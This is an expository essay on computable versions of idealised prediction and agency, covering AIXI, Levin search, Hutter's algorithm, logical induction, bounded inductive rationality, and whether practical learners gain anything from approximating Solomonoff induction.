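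The other difficulty was that Hutter's definition of value over an infinite future counted rewards only in futures that never end. Some environments in AIXI's mixture may stop producing observations. In Leike and Hutter's example, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends. The other gives a tiny reward, after which the environment continues forever without further reward. An agent that knows this and uses the original definition takes the tiny reward. Leike and Hutter propose a revised definition that counts every reward the agent receives, whether or not the environment later ends.

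The table gives their results as the number of halting oracles that would be enough to compute each agent's choices. Each oracle after the first decides whether programs that use the previous oracle halt. Zero means the choices are computable, and one means they are limit-computable.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within a small margin |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, original definition, infinite future | 3 | 2 |
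| AIXI, original definition, fixed lifetime | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI, revised definition, infinite future | 2 | 1 |
| Agent that knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | 1 | 0 |

These numbers are upper limits, but for the original definition with an infinite future, Leike and Hutter also prove that even a nearly optimal agent is not limit-computable on some universal machines. The last row shows how much of the problem comes from not knowing the environment, since a program with unlimited time can plan almost perfectly in a known, computable environment.

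The demand for limit-computability led Leike and Hutter to a definition that is easier to approximate and that also maximises expected reward, as its users wanted. This improved the ideal but left the choice among runnable programs as open as before.

### How long a powerful predictor has to be

No program learns every computable sequence, and Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that no short program learns even all the reasonably simple ones. His predictors make a single guess for each next bit, and a predictor *learns* a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it. He measures the complexity of a sequence or a predictor by the length of the shortest program for it. The result holds even when the predictor has unlimited time, memory and data.

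The proof reuses Putnam's construction, with program lengths included. Suppose a predictor's program is 1,000 bits long. A program that runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of each guess needs only a little extra code, say 50 bits. So the predictor gets every bit wrong on some sequence of complexity at most 1,050. In general, a predictor that learns all sequences of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n.

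Legg also shows that a predictor of roughly this length exists. Its program stores the number of programs of up to n bits that go on printing forever. To predict, it runs all the programs of up to n bits until that many have printed enough symbols, then uses one that agrees with the data. The stored number solves the deadline problem because it sets how many programs to wait for. But it takes up to about n bits to write down, and the predictor cannot learn it from the sequence.

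Mathematical proof is of limited use in finding such predictors. Legg proves that any consistent formal system able to express claims of the form "predictor p learns all sequences up to complexity n" can prove no such claim once n exceeds some threshold. If it could, a short program could search through all possible proofs and output the first predictor proved to learn those sequences. The program would then be a short description of that predictor, which is impossible because predictors this powerful have no short description. Legg estimates that the threshold is around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine, and infers that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

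His theorem concerns predictors that learn *every* sequence up to some complexity, so it is less discouraging for practical learning than it first appears. A short predictor can still learn many complicated sequences. For example, a program that always guesses 0 learns any sequence of a million random bits followed by endless zeros.

Legg proves that any sequence that requires a long predictor is extremely slow to generate. One short predictor learns every sequence that can be generated by a program that prints the nth bit within 2ⁿ steps for all large n. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and predicts the next bit using the first program, in a fixed order, that reproduces the data. The theorem therefore allows for a short learning algorithm that can handle any data a realistic process could produce. However, this algorithm would need about 6 × 10⁶⁰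 steps to predict the 101st bit. A version of Putnam's argument with time limits explains why a predictor this general must be slower than the programs that generate the sequences it learns.

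## Universal methods that can be computed, and what they cost

Legg's short predictor shows that an ideal can be computable and still unusable. Theorists have nevertheless designed several programs that compete with every program in some very large class. Any of them would run on an ordinary computer with enough memory and time, so their usefulness depends on how much time they take and what they guarantee.

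### Searching for answers that are easy to check

Levin described the oldest of these methods, now called Levin search, in 1973. It applies to problems whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring a large number, where the check is to multiply the proposed factors. The input is the problem and a program that checks answers. The search runs all possible programs in parallel, checks every output and stops at the first correct one. A program of length l bits gets a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the computing time. By Kraft's inequality, these fractions add up to at most 1.

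Hutter (2002) states in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that if some program of length l would find and check an answer in time t, Levin search is guaranteed to finish within time 2ˡ × t, without being given that program. The multiplier 2ˡ doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so computer scientists say the search is as fast as the best program "up to a constant factor".

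If the program is 100 bits long, about the length of twelve characters of text, and runs in one microsecond, the bound is 2¹⁰⁰ microseconds, or about 4 × 10¹⁶ years. The search would find a 20-bit program with the same running time within about a second, and a 40-bit program within 13 days.

The choice of programming language therefore matters far more for Levin search than for Solomonoff's predictor. If programs are 50 bits longer in another language, the predictor's regret bound rises by 50 bits, but Levin search's time bound rises by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. A builder who knows roughly what a solution looks like can choose a language in which programs of that kind are short. Hutter reports that researchers have solved some rather difficult learning problems by using Levin search carefully.

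Hutter also compares two versions of the search. The simpler version gives the first program on a list every second step, the second program every second step of those that remain, and so on. The other version divides its time more efficiently. The simpler version is slower by at most a constant factor, because the more efficient version is itself a program on its list. Hutter still recommends running the more efficient version, because the constant is large. This supports nostalgebraist's argument, since a search that already contains a better method can be much slower than running that method directly.

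Levin search is also hard to apply to prediction, because no program can check a forecast before the outcome is known. Levin search can look for a program that reproduces the past data, but many programs that do so output different next bits.

### Searching for proofs

Hutter's own algorithm needs no checker and avoids multiplying the running time by 2ˡ. Its input is a particular problem and a program or formal specification that defines the correct answer. It divides its time among three processes:

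- The first uses 10 per cent of the time to go through all possible proofs in a formal system. It looks for proofs that some program always gives the specified answer within a stated time bound.
- The second uses another 10 per cent to calculate these time bounds for the problem at hand.
- The third uses the remaining 80 per cent to run the program with the lowest bound so far. It runs the program for 1 step, then starts again with 2, 4, 8 and so on, switching whenever a program with a lower bound turns up.

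For any program p with such a proof, the total time is at most

5 × (p's time bound) + d × (time to calculate that bound) + c,

where d and c depend on p but not on the particular problem. Hutter's example is multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes about 2n³ steps by the standard method. If a provably correct method exists that needs only a multiple of n² log n steps, Hutter's algorithm will eventually be at most about five times slower than that method, even if no mathematician ever discovers it.

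The constants make this guarantee useless in practice. Hutter's bound for c is 40 × 2^(L+1) multiplied by a term that grows with L², where L is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits, which is very short, the first factor alone is about 9 × 10³⁰². If a builder already has a program that takes a thousand times as long as the best one, Hutter's algorithm is guaranteed to beat it only on problems for which the best program needs nearly 10³⁰⁰ steps. Reusing the proofs for later problems avoids repeating the c steps, but running them even once is impossible. Hutter warns that the usual notation for growth rates can hide such numbers, since even 10⁴² counts as a constant.

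Hutter's algorithm has to restrict its search to programs with proofs because some problems have no fastest program. The computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that for every program that solves such a problem, there is a much faster one. Hutter's algorithm is itself outside the class it searches, because a proof of its correctness within the formal system would also prove that the system is consistent. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

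Hutter applied a similar idea to action in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007). AIXItl is a computable version of AIXI that competes with all agent programs of length at most l that take at most t steps per action. Each program must output an action and an estimate of its expected future reward under AIXI's mixture of environments. AIXItl first checks all proofs up to a chosen length and keeps only the programs proved never to overestimate this reward. Before each action, it runs all the remaining programs for t steps and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate.

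AIXItl's claimed reward is guaranteed to be at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. The time per action is proportional to 2ˡ × t. With l = 100 and t = 1 microsecond, each action again takes about 4 × 10¹⁶ years. Setup takes even longer, because its time is proportional to 2 to the power of the maximum proof length, and a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program.

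AIXItl can also miss good programs. A program may act well but be unable to justify a high claim within t steps, or its claims may be reliable but have no short proof. Hutter acknowledges that he seems to have moved the problem of artificial intelligence "to a different level". He considers reducing it to questions of computation a real achievement, but anyone building an agent already faced those questions.

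### Prices that no fast trader can exploit

Logical induction deals with uncertainty about claims that calculation alone could settle, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this uncertainty. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as confident of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a computable alternative based on a stock market.

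The input is a *deductive process*, a program that prints more theorems over time. The output is a daily list of prices for mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30 per cent. A *trader* is a program that decides each day, in polynomial time, how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices. It *exploits* the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. Winnings and losses count as possible if they would occur under some assignment of truth values that fits the theorems printed so far. A market that no trader can exploit is called a *logical inductor*.

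Many good properties follow from this criterion. For example, suppose the price of a sentence kept moving between 40 and 60 cents forever. A trader could repeatedly buy one share at 40 cents and sell it at 60, making 20 cents each time without risking more than 40. Since nobody can exploit a logical inductor, its prices must converge. By similar arguments, if nobody can efficiently predict the distant digits of pi, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents.

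Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor from two parts, a trading firm and a market maker. The trading firm combines traders from a list that includes every polynomial-time trader, adding one more each day. It runs each trader under budgets of one dollar, two dollars and so on, and gives the kth trader with a budget of b dollars a weight of 2^−(k+b). The market maker then searches for prices at which the firm's strategy can gain almost nothing. Such prices always exist, because the orders must change continuously with the prices. If any of these traders could exploit the market, the firm would too, but the market maker's prices prevent this, so none of them can.

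The proof resembles the regret bound for mixtures, since the firm gains at least 2^−(k+b) times what the trader gains, minus two dollars. For log loss, taking logarithms turned the weights into a modest number of bits, but here the weights multiply the bound. Suppose the firm's total gain never exceeds one dollar. For the 50th trader with a budget of ten dollars, the proof then rules out only winnings above 3 × 2⁶⁰ dollars, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁸, though the trader may in fact win far less.

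The inductor must also be slower than the traders it beats. In this construction, the traders' time limits include every polynomial, so the daily work eventually outgrows any particular polynomial. No logical inductor can run in polynomial time. Suppose one did, and consider the sentence "The inductor's price for this sentence today is below 50 cents." A trader could calculate the price and buy if it was below 50 cents, since the sentence would then be true, or sell if it was not, since the sentence would then be false. It would make at least 50 cents either way. By repeating this with a new sentence each time the deductive process settled the last one, the trader would exploit the market. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, points out that the definition does not depend on polynomial time in particular. A different limit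 changes which traders the inductor must beat, but a similar argument applies to any limit that leaves traders enough time to calculate the prices.

Although each day's prices are computable, no program can calculate how long to wait for good ones. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a program could calculate the day by which each theorem's price will be within a given margin of one dollar, it could also decide whether any given sentence has a proof, which is impossible. So a logical inductor would not help the weather service that had to publish its forecast at six o'clock. The inductor also fully obeys the laws of logic only in the limit. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) reports no success in finding a computable probability function that naturally tracks the logical structure of arithmetic, which suggests that this kind of compromise is hard to avoid. Garrabrant and colleagues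 describe their algorithm as "ultimately impractical".

### Agents that test promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply a similar approach to decisions. Their agent faces a series of choices. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A *hypothesis* is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* satisfies two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the total shortfall between the promised rewards and the rewards received in these tests grows without limit.

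Suppose the agent must repeatedly choose between a known payment x and a payment equal to some distant binary digit of pi, which no fast program can predict. One hypothesis always recommends x and promises exactly x. Following it always earns that amount, so the agent must eventually estimate at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. Following it in tests earns about 0.5 on average, so the agent must eventually estimate at least 0.49, and hypotheses that promise amounts closer to 0.5 raise this minimum toward 0.5. The agent must also earn, on average, what it estimates, so it has to learn to take x when x is above 0.5 and the digit when x is below 0.5.

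Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction before each choice. Every hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. All active hypotheses also receive a small allowance, so that even one with a bad record can eventually bid enough to be tested again. The total allowance per round must shrink towards zero on average, because the allowance limits how much the agent can overestimate its rewards.

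The choice of allowance involves a trade-off. The table's first row uses a formula from the paper, and the second uses a more generous one that also meets the requirements. In both, hypothesis i receives nothing until after round i. The last two columns show how long a hypothesis that never wins an auction must wait before it can bid 0.5.

| Allowance for hypothesis i in round n | Limit on average overestimation after a million rounds | Wait for hypothesis 10 | Wait for hypothesis 1,000 |
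|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(n × i²) | 0.00002 | 5 × 10²² rounds | about 10^217,150 rounds |
| 1/(√n × i²) | 0.003 | 800 rounds | 6 × 10¹⁰ rounds |

A hypothesis can be tested sooner if the other bids are low, so these do not predict how the agent would behave. But both formulas satisfy the same criterion, so that criterion gives a builder no reason to prefer either.

Besides being computable, the theory differs from Solomonoff's in three ways. Its hypotheses need not predict the agent's observations, only the reward for taking the options they recommend. It also doesn't judge agents by regret. Suppose one option always pays 0.5, while the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 if it doesn't. Whichever option a deterministic agent takes, the other would have paid 0.5 more, so no such agent can have low regret. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the guaranteed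 0.5. Finally, Solomonoff's regret bound holds after every observation, whereas this theory's criterion concerns only the long run.

### The diagonal argument with a time limit

Putnam's diagonal argument also works when every program has a time limit. A program can generate the sequence that defeats a predictor using only slightly more steps per bit than the predictor uses per forecast. A method that succeeds on every sequence a program can generate in T steps per bit must therefore take more than T steps per forecast, minus the few needed to choose the bit.

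Oesterheld and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their agents, which cannot satisfy the criterion if they run within the same time limit as their hypotheses. Within that limit, one of the hypotheses could compute the agent's next choice, recommend something else and promise the maximum reward. The agent would never test this hypothesis, because testing it means choosing what it recommends. But the hypothesis would keep promising more than the agent's estimates, so the agent would violate the criterion. The proof assumes only that the agent has a real choice and estimates less than the maximum infinitely often.

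The additional computing time the agent needs can look small. If each hypothesis needs time proportional to g(t) in round t, the auction needs time proportional to g(t) × q(t), where q can grow as slowly as the builder likes, provided that it eventually exceeds every limit. But q has to cover both the number of hypotheses in the auction and the differences in their speeds. A machine with time for twenty hypotheses can include only twenty in the auction. A slowly growing q keeps the agent fast by delaying the entry of the others, so the builder still has to decide which hypotheses to include first.

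### Recent attempts to reduce the cost

*Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty et al., 2026) shows that the exponential growth can appear in the number of mistakes instead of the running time. In its setting, a learner must label data points as they arrive. The labels follow a fixed rule from a known class, but an unknown process generates the data points, and each point may depend on all the earlier ones. The only restriction on the process is that some program can generate the data within a known polynomial time limit. The learner generates artificial data from a distribution that covers all such processes and gives more weight to those with short programs, then uses this data to predict the labels.

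Voitovych and colleagues compare this to Levin search, because one algorithm handles every process within the time limit. The algorithm runs in polynomial time for a given class of rules if it can call a subroutine that finds a rule fitting the labelled examples. But its bound on the number of mistakes includes a term of about 2ᴷ × K², where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the process. For K = 100 this is about 10³⁴, so the bound is useless for any realistic amount of data. A second version has a bound that grows only in proportion to K, but takes time exponential in the number of data points.

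They also explain why it is hard to do better. Forecasting requires continuing a given sequence according to the distribution it came from. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, this can be hard even when a program can quickly generate complete sequences from that distribution. They obtain much more efficient algorithms by assuming more about the process, for example that each data point is a fixed linear function of the previous one plus random noise. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) also narrows the problem, by replacing program length with more restrictive measures of a sequence's complexity. It looks for polynomial-time predictors that make a number of mistakes nearly proportional to that complexity. In both cases, efficiency comes from an assumption about the data that the builder has to supply.

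### What a guarantee about the long run says about today

An *asymptotic* guarantee describes what happens as the amount of time or data grows without limit, so it can allow any behaviour over a finite period. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after any change to its prices on finitely many days. So a program that printed arbitrary prices for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days and sensible ones afterwards could satisfy the logical induction criterion as well as a program that was sensible from the start. A builder whose machine will run for ten years cannot use the criterion to choose between them.

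Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that a theory of how best to spend, for example, ten hours on a particular computer on any given problem "cannot exist". They ask instead that an agent learn from repeated decisions.

Asymptotic results can still identify defects that more time will never fix. If a trading strategy can make money from a forecaster forever, there is a pattern the forecaster never learns, and a builder may be able to fix this without building a logical inductor. But a program without permanent defects can still perform badly within a given budget. To ensure good performance, a builder needs a guarantee with known constants that are small enough to be useful within that budget, such as the guarantee for the mixture of three forecasters.

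## What survives when the ideal is cut down to a finite machine

Defenders of an ideal that no machine can run often say that practical methods work because they approximate it. Ngo's *Against strong bayesianism* originally quoted Yudkowsky's claim that any approximation to Bayesian reasoning "works to the extent that it approximates the ideal Bayesian calculation". After a reader objected that the essay had not refuted this claim, Ngo replaced the quotation with Yudkowsky's more cautious statement that Bayesian probability theory can explain both the successes and the failures of any approximation.

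Only the original claim would help a builder choose a program. If programs did better the closer they came to the ideal, a builder could rank them by closeness. But the builder would need a way to tell how close each program is and a reason to think that every step closer is an improvement.

### Two formulas for pi

To show that being an approximation doesn't make a method good, nostalgebraist compared different series for pi. One well-known series is named after Gottfried Leibniz:

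π = 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 + …

John Machin, an English mathematician, found a different formula, which William Jones published in 1706:

π = 16 arctan(1/5) − 4 arctan(1/239).

Here arctan t is the angle in radians whose tangent is t, and it equals t − t³/3 + t⁵/5 − … . Setting t = 1 gives Leibniz's series, which Sandifer (2009) notes converges very slowly.

| Method | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
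| Leibniz, 10 terms | 3.04184 | 0.1 |
| Leibniz, 1,000 terms | 3.14059 | 0.001 |
| Machin, 3 terms for each arctangent | 3.14162 | 0.00003 |
| The fraction 355/113 | 3.1415929 | 0.0000003 |

Leibniz's series needs about 35,000 terms to match Machin's six, and more than 3.7 million to beat 355/113.

Machin's formula and Leibniz's series have the same limit, so the limit can't explain why stopping early gives a good answer with Machin's formula and a bad one with Leibniz's. The difference comes from how quickly each formula's terms shrink. In the series for the larger arctangent in Machin's formula, each term is less than a twenty-fifth of the size of the one before, while in Leibniz's series the hundredth term is nearly as large as the ninety-ninth.

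Machin's answer is better because it is closer to pi, which is all we mean by accuracy here. To choose a formula in advance, we need to know how close it will get. The terms in these series alternate in sign and shrink, so the error is never larger than the first term left out. We can therefore work out, without knowing pi, that the error is at most 0.19 for ten terms of Leibniz's series and 0.00003 for Machin's six.

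Knowing how a series approaches its limit can also improve an estimate of that limit. The error in Leibniz's series for π after n terms is close to 1/n. Adding 1/10 to the ten-term sum gives 3.14184, which reduces the error about 400-fold.

### Every computable predictor approximates some version of the ideal

Each universal machine has its own Solomonoff predictor, so there is no single target to approximate, as there is with pi. The usual way to approximate one of these predictors is to limit the number of computation steps and raise the limit as more computing power becomes available. Sterkenburg argues that every computable predictor counts as an approximation of this kind for some universal machine and some limit.

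Suppose a program forecasts a 50 per cent chance of rain every day. We can present it as an approximation of Solomonoff induction by choosing a universal machine with two modes. If the first bit of the input is 0, the machine copies the remaining bits to its output as a record of wet and dry days. If the first bit is 1, it waits for a trillion steps and then behaves like an ordinary universal machine. This machine is still universal, since it can run any program with one extra bit and a long delay. But if we stop every computation after a trillion steps, only the first mode produces any output, so wet and dry days are always equally likely. Raising the limit would eventually include all the other programs.

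The same trick works for any other computable predictor. Describing machine learning as gradually approaching Solomonoff's ideal is therefore uninformative, because the description would fit whatever methods the field had produced. Sterkenburg accepts that some researchers may have aimed to approximate the ideal, but that doesn't settle whether they should.

A defender could reply that the two-mode machine is contrived, and that we should fix a natural machine, such as one based on an ordinary programming language, before we look at any predictors. This would block the trick. Sterkenburg allows that there may be good arguments for a preferred machine, but they would have to come from outside the theory. The theory recommends all Solomonoff predictors equally, because each converges to the true probabilities whenever the data come from a computable measure. Putnam's construction shows that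 no computable approximation has this property. The theory also gives no way to tell which approximations do better in the short run.

The remaining advice is to include as many hypotheses as possible and to give simpler ones more weight. Sterkenburg asks whether we needed "all this math" to arrive at the first recommendation, and thinks the second rules out no predictor. Every predictor corresponds to a code that gives short descriptions to the sequences to which it assigns high probability. If a predictor assigns high probability to alternating bits, 101010 is simple in its code. In another predictor's code, 111111 is simple. Both predictors favour simplicity, so a builder still has to decide which kind of simplicity suits the data.

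The regret bound still holds for every predictor we keep when we cut the mixture down. For example, we could keep only the predictors with programs of up to 20 bits and allow each one 1,000 steps per forecast. If no program is the beginning of another, there are at most about a million of them, so a machine that performs a billion steps per second could run them all in about a second. The mixture would never fall more than 20 bits behind any of them. Allowing programs of up to 40 bits would only double this bound, but each forecast could take nearly 13 days. The choice of programming language determines which predictors we leave out.

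### Why approximations need not converge

Sterkenburg credits the philosopher Sven Neth with pointing out that two defenses of Solomonoff induction don't work together. One answers the complaint that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary: defenders say the choice stops mattering as data accumulate. The other is that programs can approximate the predictions, even though no program can compute them.

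The first answer relies on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962. If every event with a positive probability under one predictor also has a positive probability under another, then the first predictor gives probability one to their forecasts converging. Solomonoff predictors meet this condition because any universal machine can simulate any other. But Sterkenburg notes that the forecasts of any two Solomonoff predictors fail to converge on some sequences.

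Computable approximations needn't meet the condition. For each computable predictor, Putnam's construction gives an infinite computable sequence to which that predictor assigns probability zero, because the probability falls by at least half with each bit. Another predictor may assign probability zero to a different sequence, and the theorem then doesn't guarantee that the two will ever agree.

Two small mixtures, A and B, each give half their initial weight to a fair coin. A gives the other half to the hypothesis that every bit is 1, while B gives it to the hypothesis that the first thousand bits are 1 and all later bits are 0. If the data are an endless run of ones, A and B make the following forecasts.

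| Ones seen so far | A's probability for another 1 | B's probability for another 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9995 | 0.9995 |
| 1,000 | almost 1 | almost 0 |
| 1,001 | almost 1 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 1 | 0.5 |

The 1,001st bit refutes B's special hypothesis and leaves it with only the coin hypothesis, so further data will never make the two agree. By Sterkenburg's argument, each counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction for some universal machine.

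A defender might accept only approximations that all rule out the same sequences. These would converge, but they would all exclude some computable patterns in advance, which is the kind of assumption the theory was supposed to avoid. Another defence is that the agent's real probabilities are the uncomputable ones and the approximation is only a tool for calculating. But a machine acts on the numbers it has calculated, so it is unclear in what sense it holds any others.

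This is a problem only for the claim that Solomonoff induction provides a universal prior that is also useful in practice. It should not trouble Bayesians who already think that a prior expresses a particular person's assumptions.

### When a limit tells us about finite cases

In his essay, Ngo argued that we shouldn't expect to learn much about thinking from an operation that resembles it only in the infinite limit. One commenter replied sarcastically that we should then also give up linear approximation, thermodynamics and big-O analysis, which compares algorithms by how fast their running times grow with input size. All three rely on limits and work well in finite cases. Another commenter suggested that their success should surprise us, and that anyone who reasons from limits in a new field should show that it works there too. This commenter's counterexample was matrix multiplication,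 where the algorithms that are fastest in the limit are impractical.

In each of the successful examples, we know how large the difference from the limit is at the size we care about. For example, linear approximation replaces the sine of a small angle x with x itself, and the error is at most x³/6. This bound is less than 0.0002 for an angle of 0.1 radians, but about 1.3 for 2 radians, which is too large for the approximation to be useful.

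In thermodynamics, the typical error shrinks as the number of molecules grows. If a box contains n molecules of gas, the number in its left half typically differs from n/2 by a fraction of about 1/√n. This is 10 per cent for a hundred molecules, but only one part in 100 billion for 10²² molecules, roughly the number in half a litre of air. Applying the gas laws to a box of a hundred molecules therefore requires allowing for these fluctuations.

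An algorithm that is fastest in the limit can be slower at practical sizes, as matrix multiplication shows. The standard method takes about 2n³ steps to multiply two n × n matrices. For the fastest known methods in the limit, the number of steps grows roughly as n^2.37, but with an enormous multiplier. If the multiplier were a trillion, such a method would be faster only for matrices with more than about 4 × 10¹⁸ rows, which no computer could store. Big-O analysis is useful for everyday algorithms because their multipliers are usually modest. One participant in the discussion of *Against strong bayesianism* remarked that this wasn't obvious in advance.

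Solomonoff induction fails this test because its predictions are only limit-computable, so no program can compute how long to wait for a given accuracy. The commenter who defended limits also pointed to the success of Bayesian methods in statistics, robotics and the study of the brain. That success is good evidence for Bayesian calculations that people and machines can carry out, but it doesn't show how close a truncated version of Solomonoff's mixture comes to the full one.

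Two readers of Yudkowsky's dialogue on Solomonoff induction disagreed about whether shortcuts would still be worth using on an unimaginably large but finite computer. One said that even with a machine that performs a googolplex of operations per second (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros), they would still want to use known shortcuts, such as sampling the more likely hypotheses and simulating only the parts of a world that affect the forecast. A program that beats every rival with unlimited computing power may lose to one of them when both have the same finite amount. The other reader replied that a large enough computer could include a simulation of our whole physical universe among its hypotheses, so a plain search would give nearly ideal results and nobody would bother with shortcuts.

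The answer depends on how many steps the computer can perform relative to the length of the program it has to find. Running every program of up to L bits for just one step can take 2ᴸ steps. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second for a year could do this for programs of up to about 84 bits, or ten characters of text. With 10¹⁰⁰ steps, it could reach 332 bits. If the shortest adequate description of our universe were 1,000 bits long, 10¹⁰⁰ steps would be too few to find it, but a googolplex would be more than enough. The second reader may well be right about the imaginary computer, but anyone using a real computer needs the shortcuts.

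### When a step towards the ideal makes things worse

Even if a builder could tell that one program was closer to the ideal than another, the closer program might be worse. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general result of this kind in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). When an ideal state requires several conditions and one can't be met, meeting all the others is generally no longer the best option. For example, a monopolist that pollutes a river charges too much and so sells too little, but its low output also limits the pollution. Breaking up the monopoly would bring the market closer to the economists' ideal in one respect but could leave people worse off.

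Learning programs can have the same problem. An ideal Bayesian predictor considers every computable pattern and makes full use of all past evidence. A program with a small pool of predictors can't do the first, and doing the second may then make its forecasts worse. For example, suppose a mixture has two members, one that always gives 1 a probability of 0.9 and one that always gives it 0.1, and the data are a hundred ones followed by a hundred zeros. After the ones, Bayes's rule has put almost all the weight on the first member, and it takes about a hundred zeros to undo this. The mixture loses 347 bits in total, while a program that ignored the data and always forecast 0.5 would lose 200.

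We can fix this by having the program move 1 per cent of each member's weight to the other member after each update, so that neither weight can become tiny. The total loss is then at most 41 bits. If the data had been two hundred ones instead, this change would have added at most about three bits to the loss.

A Bayesian can explain why forgetting helps. The new program makes exactly the same forecasts as a larger mixture that includes every possible way of switching between the two members and gives each switch a prior probability of 1 per cent. This supports Yudkowsky's more cautious claim that Bayesian theory can explain the successes and failures of approximations. But a builder who kept the two-member pool and tried to follow Bayes's rule more closely would have rejected the improvement, which was made because the data might change.

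In some cases, though, getting closer to an ideal does help. The philosopher Julia Staffel studied these cases for *coherence*, the requirement that degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. According to *Settling the Unsettled*, a review of her book *Unsettled Thoughts* (Staffel 2019), she defends the claims that rationality comes in degrees and that thinkers who fall short of the ideal should try to approximate it. *Unsettled Thoughts* offers Bayesians a justification for the second claim, which is that less incoherent beliefs are generally more accurate and better at guiding action. The book measures distance from the ideal in ways that track these benefits.

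For example, a person might believe to degree 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also to degree 0.6 that it won't. If they pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't, they will lose 20 cents either way. The table also gives a common measure of inaccuracy, the sum of the squared differences between each belief and the truth (1 for true and 0 for false).

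| Belief in rain | Belief in no rain | Certain loss | Inaccuracy if it rains | Inaccuracy if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 20 cents | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 10 cents | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | none | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | none | 0.020 | 1.620 |

The third row contains the coherent beliefs nearest to those in the first. Moving straight towards the nearest coherent beliefs always reduces this measure of inaccuracy, whether or not it rains. The beliefs in the last row are also coherent, but adopting them would roughly triple the inaccuracy if it stayed dry.

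The person in this example can calculate which coherent beliefs are nearest, and the measure of distance matches the measure of success. Sometimes a thinker can't do this calculation. *Settling the Unsettled* gives the example of unproven mathematical theorems, to which most people would understandably assign a probability of 0.5. Coherence requires a probability of 1 if the theorem is a logical truth and 0 if it is a contradiction. Moving from 0.5 to 0.9 would bring the person closer to the ideal in the first case and further from it in the second, and they can't tell which case they are in without doing more mathematics. A builder who wants to approach Solomonoff's predictions is in a similar position.

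*Why Ideal Epistemology?* (Carr 2021) defends the study of perfectly rational belief without claiming that we should always try to get closer to it. A common complaint is that this study is pointless, because if everyone falls short of the ideal, the ideal doesn't distinguish careful thinkers from conspiracy theorists. Carr responds that "ought" claims depend on a ranking of possibilities from best to worst and on which circumstances we treat as fixed. In her example, Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock. But given that it is already 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both claims are true, because they use the same ranking but treat different circumstances as fixed.

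In Carr's view, ideal and everyday standards for belief also share a ranking. Everyday standards treat some human limits on memory and computing power as fixed, and ideal standards do not. She argues that the choice of which limits to treat as fixed depends on convention and context, so only the ideal standards avoid depending on either. Many philosophers who study limited thinkers can accept a division of labour with ideal epistemology. Thorstad, who defends a theory of bounded rationality, does not argue against the need for ideal epistemology. Karlan, in *On non-ideal individual epistemology*, agrees that the two projects often have different targets, but sketches a way for philosophers of limited thinkers to challenge ideal epistemology more directly.

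Sterkenburg compares the use of Solomonoff induction as a gold standard to ideal epistemology. Yet Carr herself warns that getting closer to the ideal may not always be better. In the library example, if the library closes at six, arriving at 6:40 is closer to meeting the deadline than arriving the next morning, but Kerry would find the door locked. A builder's fixed circumstances are the machine's memory and speed, and the best program within those limits may resemble the ideal less than a worse program does.

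## Same behaviour, different algorithm

A program can resemble an ideal by giving similar outputs or by following the same procedure with less time and memory. People call both "approximating" the ideal, and some who argue for ideals switch between the two meanings without saying so.

The dispute over searching all strategies turned partly on the word "approximation". According to nostalgebraist, calling a good program an approximation of Solomonoff induction is like saying that a strong chess player approximates a rule that combines the moves of every possible player, weighted by past results. The player's moves may resemble the rule's, but the player doesn't choose them that way. A reader replied that this confused behaviour with implementation. People who call neural networks "universal function approximators" mean only that some network can come close to a given function's outputs, and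 they don't expect it to work like a logic gate that computes the same function. nostalgebraist answered that the whole argument depended on that distinction, because a description of ideal behaviour can't explain why one implementation comes closer to it than another.

The reader was right about how people use the word, but this usage doesn't help the defence of ideals. If two weather forecasters always give the actual outcome a probability of at least 0.95, their forecasts never differ by more than 0.05, however each one works. Any excellent forecaster therefore approximates any other in this sense, and this resemblance can't be what makes it excellent.

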